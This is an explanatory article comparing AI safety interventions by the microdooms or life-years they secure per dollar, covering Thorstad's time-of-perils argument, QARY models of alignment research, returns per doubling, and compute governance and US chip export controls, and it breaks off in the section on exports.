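# Comparing AI safety interventions by the years of human future they secure per dollar

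## How a reduction in risk becomes years per dollar

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the probability of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) increases this risk, and donors and governments fund several very different kinds of work intended to reduce it. To compare them on a single scale, some analysts estimate how much each kind of work lowers the risk, convert that reduction into expected years of human life, and divide by the cost. Health economists similarly compare a vaccine with a hip operation by the years of healthy life each provides per dollar.

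Funders can choose among five kinds of intervention. Alignment research is technical work on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Compute governance works through the specialised chips and data centres that large models need, for instance with export licences or a duty to report large training runs. International coordination covers treaties and looser agreements between states, including agreements to slow AI development. National regulation puts legal duties on developers in one country. Voluntary commitments are safety promises that companies make without a legal requirement.

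A funder wants to know which intervention lowers the risk most per additional dollar. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, which summarises a review of 34 areas and 77 organisations that Michael Dickens wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers where the next dollar or full-time worker would reduce risk most. The effect of the next dollar, called the marginal effect, can be well below the average effect of the money already spent, because earlier money may have bought the easy gains.

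These comparisons seem to have no standard unit. "X-risk-adjusted years per dollar" is a natural name for one, but published models mostly use related units. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an older analysis published only this July, collects prices per basis point of risk (a hundredth of a percentage point). *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses microdooms, each an absolute reduction in existential risk of one in a million, so 100 of them make a basis point. Other analysts count life-years. Still others measure an earlier step in the causal chain, using the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a year of research weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. NunoSempere recommends intermediate units of this kind as feasible, but anyone comparing research papers with policy meetings needs a common value for both,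 and so still has to estimate risk.

Whatever the unit, the numbers are judgments, because analysts can't run a randomised trial comparing worlds with and without the programme. They can instead lay out the steps from the money to the outcome and put a probability on each.

### The formula, for people alive today

In its simplest form the calculation is:

**years per dollar = (change in the chance that the programme succeeds × absolute risk reduction if it does × years at stake) ÷ cost**

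The change in the chance of success is the chance with the programme minus the chance without it. If a law has a 20% chance of passing without a campaign and a 21% chance with one, the campaign counts for one percentage point, however good the law is. Absolute risk reduction is also measured in percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 9% is one point, even though it removes a tenth of the risk. The years at stake are the years of life that a catastrophe would destroy.

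The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A programme costs $10 million and raises the chance that a safety measure is adopted from 20% to 21%. If adopted, the measure would lower existential risk this century from 10% to 9.9%. The programme therefore lowers expected risk by 1% of 0.1 percentage points, which is one in 100,000, or 10 microdooms. Each microdoom averted costs $1 million.

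The number of years secured depends on whose years count. The narrowest count includes only people alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives them 40 more years each on average, from a world life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30. The subtraction is crude, because people who have reached 60 have already escaped many of the deaths that pull down life expectancy at birth, but it is adequate here. With 8.2 billion people, 328 billion life-years are at stake. A microdoom is then worth 328,000 life-years and a basis point 32.8 million. The illustrative programme secures 3.28 million life-years for its $10 million, which is about a third of a life-year per dollar, or roughly $3 per life-year.

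Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, applied the same method to a world of 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left each, or 247 billion life-years in all. Lewis assumed an extinction risk of 1% spread evenly over the century, and a project that spends $1 billion in one year to cut that year's risk by a hundredth. The project would secure about 330,000 years of life, and dividing its budget by that number gives about $3,000 per year of life. This is a thousand times the price in the illustration, because a microdoom costs about $1 billion in Lewis's example and $1 million in the illustration.

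Lewis's reported mean, however, is $9,200 per life-year, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The gap probably arises because the model draws its inputs from distributions. Averaging dollars per year gives great weight to draws in which the project saves very few people, and a draw in which it saves nobody has an infinite cost per year. In years per dollar, that same draw counts as zero. This is a good reason to use years per dollar when averaging over uncertain effects.

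### When future generations count

Someone who also gives weight to people not yet born needs to know how long humanity would last if it escaped the catastrophe, and that depends on later risk. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works from a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed. Suppose that the risk is r in every century, for ever, and that each century has the same value provided humanity survives it. The expected number of centuries is

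(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

At r = 20% that makes four centuries, and at 0.1% nearly a thousand.

If an intervention cuts this century's risk, and no other's, by a fraction f, that risk falls from r to (1 − f)r. Every term of the sum contains the chance of surviving this century exactly once, so the sum rises in proportion to that chance, from (1 − r) ÷ r to (1 − r + fr) ÷ r. The difference is fr ÷ r, or f centuries. Cutting the risk by 1% therefore adds one year, whether the risk is 2% or 50%. A higher r makes the absolute cut larger but shortens the future it protects by the same factor.

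The gain is larger if the risk falls to q per century after this century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last 1 ÷ q centuries, this one included. Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, so the gain is f × r ÷ q centuries. With illustrative values of f = 1%, r = 10% and q = 0.1%, the gain is 100 years, compared with 1 year under constant risk.

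Only the years at stake have changed. If the population stays at 8.2 billion, the illustrative $10 million programme comes out as follows.

| Whose years count, and what later risk is | Life-years at stake | Worth of one microdoom | Life-years per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today only | 328 billion | 328,000 | 0.33 |
| All generations, risk stays at 10% per century | 8.2 trillion | 8.2 million | 8.2 |
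| All generations, risk falls to 0.1% after this century | 820 trillion | 820 million | 820 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2,500, even though the programme and its effect on this century's risk are the same in both.

### Thorstad's argument and the time of perils

Some writers give figures much higher than 820. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* illustrates the calculation behind such figures before questioning it. It multiplies a cut in extinction risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar by an expected future of 1.40 × 10⁵² lives to get 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. Thorstad argues against the general claim behind such figures, that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He calls this the astronomical value thesis.

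People who hold this thesis often also believe that the risk is high. Thorstad's benchmark for that belief is a 20% risk this century. Under constant risk, the two views are in tension. Removing all of this century's risk adds at most one century. For a reduction of a given size in percentage points, a higher risk estimate weakens the case, because the reduction is worth its size divided by r. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times more if the risk is 0.2% than if it is 20%.

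He then considers two assumptions that might rescue the thesis for the pessimist. The first is that later centuries may be worth more, because more people will live in them and live better. At 20% risk per century, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is then worth half as much as the present century if value grows linearly, and 4.5 times as much if it grows with the square of time. At 0.2% risk, the quadratic case gives 49,950 times as much, so the value is enormous only if risk is already low. The second assumption is that an action today may lower the risk in all future centuries. At 20% risk, a 10% cut in every century is worth five ninths of the present century, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45 times as much as the present century.

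A later fall in risk raises the value of a cut now more than any of these. The time of perils hypothesis holds that humanity is passing through a dangerous period and will be fairly safe if it survives. Thorstad accepts the arithmetic. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. (The running text of his draft gives 160, but the correct figure from his table and formula is 16.) The value shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer. It is 8.3 centuries if the period lasts five centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty, because humanity would then very probably perish in a later century even if it survived this one.

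Thorstad doubts that risk will fall as far as the pessimist needs. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad asks for a mechanism strong enough to produce that fall. He thinks greater political unity, for example, would be too weak. It would make governments care about everyone's survival and not only their own citizens', but several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people. For them, unification would multiply the number of people they care about by twenty at most, and the pessimist needs a much larger fall in risk than that. He rates an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more highly. Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value further consumption less and survival more, so they move labour and research into safety and the risk eventually heads towards zero. Thorstad replies that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas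 pessimists mostly fear dangers from technology. The result also requires societies to divide their resources optimally, and safety is a global public good that each country would prefer others to pay for.

AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single actor able to manage the remaining risks. *High risk, low reward* discusses this reply only in a footnote, although it is the one that bears most directly on AI. Thorstad sets it aside as too large a question for one paper. That is reasonable, but the long-run value of AI safety work depends most on this version of the hypothesis, which the paper leaves open.

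*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, argues that nobody should be very confident either way about humanity's very long-run survival, and that even a constant extinction risk might be far below 0.1% a year. Even a small chance that risk will fall can greatly raise the value of reducing it now. In the illustration, if the drop to 0.1% has only a 10% probability and a constant 10% has a 90% probability, the expected future, given survival of this century, is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 centuries. The 1% cut is then worth about 11 years instead of 1, and more than nine tenths of that value comes from the unlikely drop. Thorstad's argument therefore applies in full only to someone nearly certain that the risk will stay high. Still, the larger figures depend on a forecast about distant centuries that no evidence available now can settle.

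### When the years at stake drop out of a ranking

A funder who only wants to rank interventions often doesn't need that forecast. If two programmes lower the risk of the same catastrophe over the same period, dividing one programme's years per dollar by the other's cancels the years at stake and leaves the ratio of their microdooms per dollar. The ranking is therefore the same in every row of the table above.

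A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* recommends the microdoom as a unit because someone who expects 10²⁰ future people and someone who expects 10⁴⁰ can both use it to compare programmes without settling who is right. Another commenter objects that they may also disagree about how long the dangerous period will last. A microdoom is a cut in total existential risk, so lowering this century's share of the risk averts fewer microdooms if the danger continues for many centuries. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* likewise says that taking a basis point off cumulative risk is a much greater achievement than taking one off the risk per century.

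Risk in later centuries shrinks the benefit of reducing risk now, but it does not change the ranking of programmes that act on this century's risk. If the risk is 20% per century for N centuries, cutting this century's risk by one in a million lowers total risk by (0.8)^(N−1) millionths, because humanity must still survive the other N − 1 centuries. This factor is 0.8 for two centuries and 0.13 for ten. It is the same for all these programmes, so it cancels when they are compared.

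The cancelling fails when programmes act at different times. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts 332 billion life-years at stake for 8.3 billion people with 40 years each. In its low case, extinction arrives in 30 years, when only 10 of those 40 years would remain, so the stake falls to 83 billion. If only people alive today count, reducing the risk of a catastrophe next year by one microdoom is worth about four times as much as the same reduction for a catastrophe 30 years away. Lewis also notes that, on this view, the same spending saves less if it comes ten years later, because some of today's people will have died and their successors do not count. The 30-year difference hardly changes the stake for someone who counts 100,000 years of future generations.

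Delay also breaks the conversion from risk to years. Suppose an agreement postpones a dangerous AI system by a year but doesn't change the odds once the system arrives, so it averts no microdooms. If the system carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, the agreement still gives 8.2 billion people a 10% chance of an extra year they would otherwise have lost. That makes 820 million expected life-years, as much as 2,500 microdooms at the rate for people alive today. But delay can also lose years, because people die while waiting for the benefits of a successful superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability). Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day and thinks such a system could raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If he is right, research that turns a catastrophe into a success secures 1,400 years per person while a permanent ban secures 40, so the same number of years per microdoom can't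 be used for both.

Counting future generations changes the ranking of programmes most when one of them targets a smaller catastrophe. In an illustrative comparison, two programmes cost the same. The first averts 10 microdooms, and the second lowers by 100 in a million the chance of a disaster that kills half of humanity. If only people alive today count, the second programme secures five times as much, 16.4 million life-years against 3.28 million. If future generations also count, risk falls to 0.1%, and the survivors soon rebuild, the first programme secures 8.2 billion life-years, about 500 times as much as the second. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the survivors rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* that recovery depends on people's decisions about having children, which depend on economic and social conditions,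 so a disaster with survivors might also leave the population lower for a very long time. Many programmes reduce both kinds of risk. A commenter on Lewis's estimate suspects that most of the benefit comes from reducing the risk of smaller catastrophes, and that including it might raise the total tenfold.

### Whose dollars

The cost in the formula can be the funder's or society's, and the choice can change how programmes rank. If the illustrative $10 million programme is a campaign for a rule that firms would spend $100 billion complying with, and it raises the chance of the rule by one percentage point, it adds an expected $1 billion to other people's costs. The campaign still secures a third of a life-year per dollar the funder spends, but only about 0.003 per dollar of cost to society. A $10 million research programme that reduced risk by the same amount and imposed no costs on anyone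 else would tie with the campaign on the funder's costs, but would secure about a hundred times as many life-years per dollar on society's.

A donor with a fixed budget has reason to use the figure that counts only the funder's spending, since that is the money the donor controls, but this figure treats everyone else's money as free. A government's cost-benefit analysis has to count everyone's spending.

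Funders with different budgets can also sensibly pay different amounts. NunoSempere estimates the price at which the funders concerned with existential risk could together bring it to zero by spending everything they have. He gets about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range from $1.5 million to $13.2 million. For civilisation as a whole, he imagines a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and takes the risk from 100% to zero, which works out at about $3 billion per basis point, roughly 500 times as much. He uses the lower figure to identify offers that funders should readily accept and the higher one to reject hopeless ones, but neither is an estimate of what a basis point actually costs.

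The prices that people quote are further apart still. Those in NunoSempere's collection run from $100 million per basis point to upwards of $70 billion, partly because people are answering different questions. Some estimate what the lives saved are worth. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* uses $10 million per statistical life, which a commenter contrasts with the roughly $5,000 for which a good global health charity saves one. Others ask at what price reducing existential risk would beat such a charity. A funder choosing among AI safety programmes needs neither figure, only the lowest price at which the next basis point can be bought. NunoSempere compares the case to buying headphones, which he once valued at $6,000 or more. Excellent ones cost less than $500, so he has no reason to pay what they are worth to him.

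Converting a published figure into a cost per basis point takes care. NunoSempere cites a Rethink Priorities model whose default inputs are a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and gives the cost as $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. If the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, it equals 60 basis points, and each costs $133 million to $333 million.

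## Alignment research

Analysts quantify alignment research more often than other kinds of AI safety work, mainly because researchers' time, its chief input, is easy to count. Researchers have salaries, and a funder can track how many students from a training course go into research. A treaty campaign has no comparable unit. But calculating the years of human future secured per dollar also requires estimating how much the research reduces risk. Published estimates cover the years of research in detail but mostly guess at the reduction in risk.

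### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models to help it choose among programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines their unit, the QARY, as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist is at peak productivity and works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them). Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less.

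For each participant in a programme, the model multiplies seven factors and adds up the results over a 60-year career:

**QARYs = sum over the career of (research time × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)**

A scientist has a role weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. The benefit of a programme is the number of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) expected with it minus the number expected without it. Suppose a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, who each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and working for 58 years. Without the programme, they would choose topics irrelevant to safety. If every other factor is 1, each student contributes 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the group contributes 11.6, or 58 per $1 million.

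The Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million ten-day programme with scholarships for secondary school students, shows how much each factor matters. Adding the factors to the model one after another changes the programme's score as follows.

| Factors brought in | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 130 | 15 |
| Chance of reaching each research career, and role | 350 | 39 |
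| Ability and relevance | 3,100 | 340 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, and time discount | 43 | 4.7 |

Relevance accounts for most of the jump to 340, since Atlas participants are only slightly above average in ability in the model. The fall to 4.7 comes largely from the time discount, because these students start research late and each year of delay makes their work worth 20% less. The analysis counts only benefits to technical safety research, although Atlas had broader aims. Most of the inputs are first guesses, and the analysts had not discussed the Atlas inputs with its main organisers.

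Among the other student programmes, a summer course for undergraduates scores 19 QARYs per $1 million, a student group at a top university 140, and research stipends for undergraduates 340. Paying a talented scientist for a year scores 170. The scientist costs $500,000 and produces 84 QARYs in that year, because the model assumes the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Any ranking in QARYs therefore depends on the Center's opinion of which topics matter.

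The highest score went to a safety social at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It cost $5,200 and produced an estimated 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per $1 million, about 6,000 times the score for Atlas. The event cost around $15 a head, and many of the guests were professors. In the model, the guests' research moves very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. The model includes anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who reran the code found that, in the model, the social raised the average relevance of a guest's research by about 25% and added half a QARY per guest, and thought both figures surprisingly high. The Center got such inputs by asking the people who run the programmes, which it concedes is not a robust way to estimate something so important. A funder also could not spend $1 million on socials and get the same return per dollar. A workshop at the same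 conference scored 3,300, but the Center expects workshops to scale much better.

The time discount also affects the choice between teaching students and influencing people who already do research. The Center argues that the first people in a young field influence everyone who follows, so early work is worth more. At a discount of 20% a year, one year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. Others think the best safety work will need more advanced models than exist now. Someone who values research 20% more for each year of delay would give up a year of research today for 0.23 of a year then. The value of the student's future work differs by a factor of about 26 between these two views.

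None of this measures how much the research reduces risk. To estimate that, an analyst also has to know how likely the research is to solve a safety problem, whether the companies building dangerous systems would use the solution, and how much of the total risk came from that problem. The Center considered measuring its programmes in basis points of existential risk but thought this would require very strong assumptions. QARYs also give no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. The Center suggests a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but setting one requires the same missing estimate of risk reduction.

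### Models that go as far as risk

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compare the long-term cost-effectiveness of two kinds of work. One is safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every human task. The other is work on foods that people could produce if a nuclear war or an eruption blocked the sun. Their Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain input at random from a range, repeats this thousands of times, and collects the results.

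On average, they estimate the risk from AGI at about 5%. They expect about 500 people to be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive, and they assume that doubling the total amount of work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each of the 500 extra researchers would therefore avert an average of 0.006% of the risk. Because returns diminish, the first would achieve about 1.4 times that average. A new researcher also attracts others, so the field gains 2.3 people in all, and the first one costs $6 million over a career. Multiplying these averages gives about 10 microdooms for $6 million, or 1.7 per $1 million. The model leaves out the salaries of the people attracted later, as the paper acknowledges. Counting all 2.3 salaries lowers the result to about 0.75 per $1 million.

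The paper's 90% interval is much wider than that correction. It runs from 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1 × 10⁻¹¹ of humanity's future potential per dollar. That is 0.02 to 10 microdooms per $1 million, or $50 million down to $100,000 per microdoom. Three of the seven inputs, including the effect of doubling the work, follow lognormal distributions, whose long upper tails pull the mean above the median. This is largely why the average inputs give 1.7 microdooms per $1 million, while the interval's midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.45.

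With inputs partly from a survey of risk researchers, the model gives an 84% probability that the hundred-millionth dollar for resilient foods does more good than the next dollar for AGI safety. With Sandberg's own inputs, the probability is 93%. But the model's authors work on resilient foods, and only 8 of the 32 researchers they surveyed replied, half of whom were affiliated with the organisation that ran the survey. The model also compares a field with almost no funding to one with an assumed $3 billion of spending. The next dollar can easily do more good in a small field even if that field should get less money overall. In a companion study, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues are 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on coping with a loss of industry would do more good than spending on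 AGI safety, but they think AGI safety should receive more in total.

Two estimates from April 2026 calculate the years of life secured per researcher. In its low case, the LessWrong post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts 83 billion life-years at stake and assumes that 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. Each researcher then secures about 40 years of life per year of work. In its median case, 500 billion life-years are at stake, and 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five points. Each then secures a million years of life per year of work. The median result is about 25,000 times the low one. Only a factor of six comes from the life-years at stake, and the rest comes from guesses about what the field can achieve.

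In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, presents a calculator for people choosing a career, meant to give a figure that sceptics would accept. Hazem estimates that a student who graduates in 2029 will work for about 3.6 years before AGI arrives, and that a beginner does as much in that time as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. The whole field is expected to do about 15,000 of these average-researcher years. Hazem also assumes a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have filled the post, and that about 90 billion present and future lives are at stake. On these assumptions, the career is worth as much as donating $13.6 million to charities that save a life for $4,000.

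The calculator used 0.75% as the probability of an AI catastrophe and cited the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. A member of the group pointed out the error, and Hazem added a correction in May. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources, no longer knew where the 0.75% came from, and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Since the value of the career is proportional to the risk, using 25% multiplies it by 33, to about $450 million. The error made the estimate far too low, so Hazem's argument for a minimum value still holds, but the same carelessness could as easily have made the estimate too high.

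To compare these estimates, the table converts them to microdooms per $1 million, assuming for illustration that a researcher costs $250,000 a year.

| Estimate | Microdooms per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues, 90% interval | 0.02 to 10 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case | 0.002 |
| The same, median case | 8 |
| Hazem, with an AI risk of 0.75% | 0.04 |
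| Hazem, with an AI risk of 25% | 1.4 |

The LessWrong figures are averages over the whole field, so the next researcher would achieve less.

### Returns per doubling

Denkenberger's model and Hazem's both assume that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. Going from 500 researchers to 1,000 then achieves about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each additional researcher adds less as the field grows. A reader had proposed this rule in 2022 in response to an earlier career estimate, which divided the field's whole effect by its headcount. The reader objected that 500 researchers would have far more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have.

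The reader suggested that a doubling might remove 5% to 10% of the risk. Hazem uses 5% in the post and mentions 7% in a later comment. Denkenberger and colleagues use an average of 3%, with a range of 0.1% to 10%. Nobody has measured this effect, and no experiment could, because there is only one world in which to observe the development of advanced AI.

Another reader doubted that any smooth curve describes research. Even a brilliant researcher may have almost no chance of solving alignment alone, while an organisation built around that person might have a good chance. Returns would then rise before they fell, and someone who joined at the right moment would achieve much more than the rule predicts. This seems right for single projects. However, a funder who can't predict where the curve bends can do little except average over the possibilities, and the average may look much like steady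 diminishing returns.

### An illustrative figure for alignment research

The inputs below are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose AI poses a 10% existential risk, doubling the field removes 7% of that risk, and the field spends $500 million a year. A donor adds $1 million a year for ten years.

Over the decade the field spends $5 billion, so a doubling costs another $5 billion and lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points, or 7,000 microdooms. The donor's $10 million raises total spending by 0.2%. That is log₂(1.002) = 0.0029 of a doubling, and it averts about 20 microdooms, or 2 per $1 million. In general,

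**microdooms per dollar = 1,000,000 × risk × share removed per doubling ÷ (0.69 × total spending),**

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If only people alive today count, 2 microdooms per $1 million is worth about 0.66 life-years per dollar.

A 90% interval from 0.2 to 20 microdooms is reasonable for such a calculation, because three independent inputs that could each be nearly four times too high or too low combine to a factor of ten either way. The risk could then be between about 2.6% and 38%, for instance, and the share removed per doubling between 1.9% and 26%. The interval is still narrower than the one in Denkenberger's model. If the distribution is lognormal with a median of 2 microdooms, its mean is 5.3.

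The $500 million figure for annual spending needs checking because the result is inversely proportional to it. Recent estimates of the field's size count people, not dollars. Hazem cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people, roughly 600 of them in technical work, and the LessWrong estimate's author heard from several people in 2026 that the number was around 2,000. At $250,000 per person, the total would be $275 million to $500 million a year. The true total is probably higher, because it should also include the computing power that AI companies use for safety research and the shares they give to safety staff. If the field spends $2 billion a year, the illustration falls to 0.5 microdooms per $1 million. Spending figures also go out of date quickly. Denkenberger and colleagues put funding for AGI safety at about $10 million a year in 2022, and at that level the same formula gives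 100 microdooms per $1 million.

The illustration can also be used to convert QARYs to microdooms. If paying a talented scientist produces 170 QARYs and averts 2 microdooms per $1 million, each QARY corresponds to about 0.012 microdooms averted. At that rate, Atlas averts 0.06 microdooms per $1 million and the NeurIPS social averts 340. Both figures are outside the interval from 0.2 to 20, which describes typical alignment research rather than every alignment project. There is good reason to doubt the social's score, because it implies that a $5,200 event did as much good as $900,000 of ordinary research.

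### When safety research raises the risk

Every estimate so far has assumed that safety research does some good. Denkenberger and colleagues compare only beneficial effects, because they think harm is unlikely and could affect either field. The illustrative interval comes from a lognormal distribution, which can't take negative values, so it covers only the size of a benefit. Several critics think the hardest part of the question is whether the research helps or harms.

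Their main argument is that safety research can lead companies to deploy products that are still too dangerous. Companies won't sell a household robot that sometimes kills children, so an obvious safety failure keeps a product off the market. Research that fixes the failure makes the product safer but also more likely to be sold. The developer weighs the remaining danger against its own expected gain and ignores most of what the rest of the world and future generations would lose. It may therefore accept a level of risk that is far too high for everyone else.

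Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system has a 40% chance of being deployed and, if deployed, a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 8%. Safety research lowers the second probability to 15%, but also makes the system look acceptable, which raises the chance of deployment to 60%. The total risk rises to 9%, even though the system itself is safer.

How often partial progress in alignment research does harm depends on how AI systems fail. If failures worsen gradually as systems become more capable, even partial progress reduces the damage, and companies see warnings in time to act. If systems behave well up to some threshold and then fail catastrophically, partial progress mostly removes the early warnings. Research on today's models is also more likely than abstract theory to help sell products, and companies would have done more of it anyway. But theory could do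 more harm than the practical work if it supplied the last piece needed to make a nearly safe system profitable.

Safety research can also speed up AI development in general. A forum post estimated that 400 hours of work on a machine learning project with no safety purpose would bring advanced AI forward enough for people alive today to lose about 17 years of life in total, or 85 years per researcher-year. A safety project that sped up AI by the same amount would do more harm than good in the low case of the LessWrong estimate, where a researcher-year secures 40 years of life. In the median case, where it secures a million, the harm would be tiny by comparison. The grantmaker Alexander Berger has passed on a larger worry from the scientist Michael Nielsen, that concern about AI risk helped create DeepMind and OpenAI and so accelerated the whole field. Berger didn't endorse the claim but thought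 it deserved more attention.

A model can easily include a chance of harm. In reply to a critic, Hazem suggested a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which gives an expected cut of 8%. In Rethink Priorities' similar model, a 20% chance that alignment research does as much harm as it would otherwise do good reduces its expected benefit by 40%, and a 50% chance reduces it to zero. Instead of adjusting the inputs, Hazem's critic advises people to stay out of the field until they can explain how earlier safety work did harm and how theirs will avoid it. This advice is more useful to a donor choosing among projects, because the chance of harm differs so much between them.

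### Automated research and the price of a research year

AI systems can now do part of the research, so a year's worth of research can cost less than a researcher's annual salary. Suppose $50,000 of compute and supervision produces as much as a researcher paid $250,000 does in a year. A $1 million donation then buys 20 years' worth of research instead of 4.

Under the rule of fixed returns per doubling, a donation's effect is proportional to its share of all the research. If everyone can buy research at the lower price, the whole field produces five times as much and the donor's share stays the same, so the donation doesn't necessarily avert five times as many microdooms. Five times the research is 2.3 doublings, which would lower the illustrative risk from 10% to about 8.4%. That very large gain comes from the cheaper technology. The next $1 million averts about 1.7 microdooms, slightly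 fewer than before, because less risk remains.

The donor's share shrinks if AI companies then put much more compute into safety. If they add another $5 billion a year, the illustrative figure falls below 0.2 microdooms per $1 million, the bottom of the interval. A donor might still do well by funding work that the companies neglect. A LessWrong post of May 2026 claimed that almost nobody was building the tools needed to turn more than $100 million of compute credits into mathematics useful for safety. If so, the first to build them would face much less crowding than the field-wide total suggests.

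Human checking also limits how far the price of automated research can fall. If checking an automated research year takes a tenth of a researcher's year, the automated year costs at least $25,000, however cheap compute becomes. Weak results that nobody catches would also reduce the automated year's value, just as low ability or relevance reduces the QARYs in a human research year.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models safety research with compute, rather than staff, as the input. The model follows one AI company through 18 months of very rapid progress. The company gives half its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. How much it learns about safety depends on the share of its compute that goes to safety research, not the amount. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers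 the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a more dangerous version.

These results describe a constructed scenario, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. They are far more optimistic than the rule of 7% per doubling, under which a fall from 25% to 14% would take eight doublings, or 256 times as much research. The burden also takes a different form, since customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. In this model too, the outcome changes if safety research also makes AI more capable, and Gan notes that an outside inspector would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities research.

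## Compute governance

Developers need chips to train dangerous AI systems, safety researchers need the same chips, and governments can count them. Compute governance covers policies that regulate AI by controlling or monitoring these chips. Governments can track chips, for instance through a registry or by making cloud companies check who their customers are. Export controls keep chips away from particular buyers. Compute thresholds place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. Safeguards in the hardware could enforce rules more directly. For example, an auditor might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

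*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. It is quantifiable in operations per second. Finally, very few companies make it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies.

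### From a policy dollar to a lower risk

A dollar spent on compute policy pays for research, drafting or advocacy, which may make a rule more likely. Officials then have to enforce the rule, enforcement has to prevent or slow some dangerous training runs, and this has to make a catastrophe less likely. Each step that might fail reduces the expected benefit.

Analysts have measured enforcement in some detail, and its effect on developers to a lesser extent. They have far less evidence about how much a dollar of advocacy raises the chance that a rule is adopted, or how much slowing training runs reduces existential risk.

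US chip policy in 2026 shows why the effect of spending on policy advocacy is hard to trace. In January the government eased its chip controls on China, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In November it tightened them, days after Huang had left the post. The Commerce Department described the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, treats that wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A group that had spent $50 million campaigning for tighter controls could have claimed success in November even if it had no influence.

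### Exports and smuggling

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Until this January, officials by default refused licences for Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. They now consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing, a 25% tariff and a cap on Chinese sales at half of American ones. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission from Beijing, which restricts imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors.

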